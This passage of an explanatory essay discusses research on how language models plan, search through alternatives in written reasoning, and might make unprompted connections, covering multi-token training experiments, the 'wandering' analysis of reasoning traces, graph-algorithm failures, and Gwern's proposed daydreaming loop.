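The order of each triplet makes the task hard to learn through ordinary next-token training. The sensible way to create a triplet is to choose the parent first and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. By the time the model has to predict the parent, both children are already in its input, so it only needs to find what they share. This is the same Clever Hans cheat as in the star graphs, and it means that predicting the parent doesn't train the model to plan ahead.

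The model then has to learn to predict the second child from the first, one pair at a time. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are only 5,000 parent-child links but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model that plans ahead could manage with on the order of 5,000 examples, while one that learns pairs needs on the order of 245,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with two alternatives that make a model predict several tokens together. *Teacherless training*, which they combined with ordinary training, hides the earlier tokens of the correct answer so that the model can't use them to predict the later ones. A *diffusion model* starts with every token masked and fills in the whole sequence over several steps. In a 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma, the teacherless method raised creativity nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. Models trained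 in the ordinary way mostly failed by repeating their training examples.

The benefit of teacherless training depended on model size. In a much smaller version of GPT-2, it helped little or not at all, whereas a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as a model trained the ordinary way. The researchers expect the gap to narrow with more training data, since ordinary training can learn the pairs if it sees enough of them. The result therefore concerns how efficiently models learn, unlike the complete failures on star graphs.

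A model's answers usually vary because a program picks each token partly at random from the model's probabilities. In the second experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues instead put a meaningless random string, or seed, before each training example. When they later gave the model new seeds and always took its most likely next token, it still produced varied and original triplets. In the larger model, random picking without a seed produced almost no original triplets.

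The researchers don't know why an arbitrary seed string helps. One of their guesses is that it lets the model settle on one idea at the start, so the model doesn't have to track several ideas and work out probabilities that cover all of them. If so, holding many candidates at once would make it harder to produce an answer that depends on several choices fitting together.

These tasks are still far from invention, because the training examples show the model exactly what kind of connection counts and only the particular points are new. A person inventing a riddle or a hypothesis has to recognise an interesting connection without thousands of examples of the same kind. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, summarising news articles, and found that the larger models trained to predict several tokens at once produced only slightly more varied summaries. Still, the experiments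 add to the evidence that a model can have all the links it needs but, because of how it was trained, rarely combine them.

### Trying alternatives in writing

A chain of thought makes it much easier for a model to try one possibility, reject it and try another. The model can write down a candidate, check it against the question and note if it fails. It can then refer back to this record while it tries something else.

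Word-grouping puzzles such as the *New York Times* game Connections show how writing down intermediate steps can help. The player has to sort 16 words into four groups of four, which can be done in 2,627,625 ways. The setter usually includes words that fit more than one group, so the most obvious four may be wrong. A solver who writes down a possible group can check whether the remaining 12 words form three more, and abandon the group if they don't. Someone who has to give the whole answer at once can't check a first group this way.

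Chain of thought therefore lets a model do most of what a search requires, which is to consider alternatives, test them, and return to earlier steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so in an orderly way. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that writing out ideas is an efficient way to look for new connections, because a model may have to try an impossibly large number of candidates.

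### Systematic search or wandering?

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives three conditions for a systematic written search. Every step must be a move that the problem allows, the search must reach a solution, and every step must help to reach a solution or rule something out. The paper calls a search that breaks any of these conditions *wandering*.

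They use a simple formula to explain why wandering can go unnoticed. Suppose a solution lies at the end of a tree of depth d, and at each decision the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q. With m solutions in the tree, the chance of finding at least one is

success = 1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

If q is 0.9 and there are ten solutions, the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at depth 10, 77 per cent at depth 20 and 15 per cent at depth 40. A test that stopped at depth 10 would make the model look almost perfect. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions that share a branch would be lost together.

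Lu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on eight tasks that each have a standard method of solution. One was a game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, a solution is 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, repeated the same few attempts about 90 times until it ran out of space. In other tasks, models skipped parts of the problem, went back to the wrong place after a dead end, or gave conclusions that didn't match their own working.

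To measure how common wandering was, the researchers asked six models to list every different order of a set of items, and counted how many they found. All six found a smaller share as the number of possible orders grew. This is weak evidence of wandering, because a model that followed a perfect plan but made occasional slips would also do worse on longer lists. The open models also had too little space to list all 40,320 orders of eight different items, since they could write at most 32,768 tokens. The individual transcripts are better evidence, though they come from models that are now well over a year old.

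People also wander in this sense. In the Remote Associates Test experiment, students had only three cues to keep in mind, but 532 of their roughly 10,900 guesses were words they had already typed for the same problem, not counting immediate repeats.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where written search goes wrong. The study uses 2,700 graphs of up to 160 points, drawn from real networks such as streets and airline routes, and sets nine tasks of three kinds. *Enumeration* tasks require checking all the possibilities, for example to find the heaviest triangle. *Exploration* tasks require following paths and backing up, for example to count the points within a given distance. *Intuition* tasks suit a method that makes the best immediate choice at each step, for example to connect every point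 using links with the lowest total weight.

Nearly all the models did best on enumeration and worst on intuition. On the largest graphs, the answer that GPT-5 mini gave most often was right for 77 per cent of enumeration problems, under 40 per cent of exploration problems and about 10 per cent of intuition problems. The labels describe the tasks, and some tasks take more work than others, so these results do not by themselves show that the models prefer working through every case to using judgement. Finding the point with the most links requires one pass through a list, whereas connecting 160 points with the lowest total weight takes a long series of choices that each depend on earlier ones.

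On exploration problems, Qwen3-32B made mistakes in carrying out its method (a rate of 35.3 per cent) more often than it chose an unsuitable one (5.5 per cent). It also misremembered the graph in more than a fifth of cases. When the researchers kept a graph the same and only gave its points longer names, DeepSeek R1's score on the triangle task fell from 100 to 22 per cent as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

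They then let three of the models write and run a program. GPT-5 mini had solved none of the largest lowest-cost problems in words, but it solved all of them with code. The model could evidently specify a systematic method precisely, but it couldn't reliably keep track while carrying out hundreds of steps in prose. These failures are therefore poor evidence that models lack a search method.

Models also spent much of their written reasoning on checking earlier work, and in most cases fewer than 30 per cent of these checks found a mistake. Zhang and colleagues call the checking ineffective, but even a perfect checker would rarely find a mistake if most of the earlier work was right. A fairer measure would be the share of existing mistakes that the checks caught.

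Written reasoning is thus a search, unlike direct recall, because it involves proposing alternatives, testing them and sometimes going back. In these experiments the search was unreliable, and its failures came at least as much from losing track as from lacking a plan.

### Connections that nobody asked for

All these tasks give the model a goal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked more broadly why language models, which have far more facts stored than any person knows, have apparently never made a major discovery by connecting two of them. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern treats this as a real puzzle, because tens of millions of people had by then used such models seriously.

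Gwern suggests that language models lack two abilities. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't build on its own ideas from one conversation to the next. It also doesn't think between tasks, whereas people often have ideas about things they weren't working on, especially when their minds wander. He proposes that the brain may constantly combine memories in the background and bring only the interesting results to consciousness. He offers this as an illustration of a possible answer and doesn't claim to know that the brain works this way.

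A model could imitate such a process with a *daydreaming loop*:

- A program picks two concepts at random from a store of knowledge.
- One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
- A second model, the critic, judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful.
- Good results go into the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

Combining two concepts at a time may be enough, because a successful pair becomes a single item that can be combined with a third. The method is deliberately wasteful because, Gwern argues, the most valuable connections may be between concepts that look unrelated, and a program that kept only plausible pairs would miss them. He guesses, from a loose comparison with people, that this background work could take up to 20 times as much computing as answering questions directly.

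Whether the loop would work depends mainly on the critic. A store of 100,000 concepts contains about 5 billion pairs. Suppose one pair in a million, or 5,000 in total, hides a valuable connection. A critic that recognised all of these but also accepted one in a thousand of the worthless pairs would let through about 5 million bad ideas. Only about one accepted idea in a thousand would be any good, and the bad ones would go back into the store and be used to generate more. Gwern relies on the fact that judging an idea is often easier than having it, as with a joke, but he also warns that a search like this may find whatever fools the critic. A program can check a proof in mathematics, while a hypothesis in biology may need months of experiments.

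The two-hop experiments suggest another reason why models might make few such connections. Models that must answer immediately often fail to connect two facts they have learned, even when the question specifies which facts to use. Writing out the steps largely solves this problem. Without a question, though, nothing brings the two facts together, and writing out steps helps only if something leads the model to write about both facts in the same place.

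The apparent lack of major discoveries by language models may also be less puzzling than it seems. Such discoveries are rare among people too, and most people who know a great deal never make one. Nobody knows how many to expect from a model trained on text from across the internet. A model may also have mentioned a promising connection without anyone noticing, because few users could have told that it was new.

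Gwern's premise describes the models of mid-2025, so later discoveries by models could overturn it. To judge whether a discovery does, we would need to know who chose the problem, whether the prompt already contained the decisive facts, and whether anyone had published the connection before. A model that proves a theorem at a mathematician's request may have searched extensively for the proof, but the mathematician supplied the starting point and the goal.
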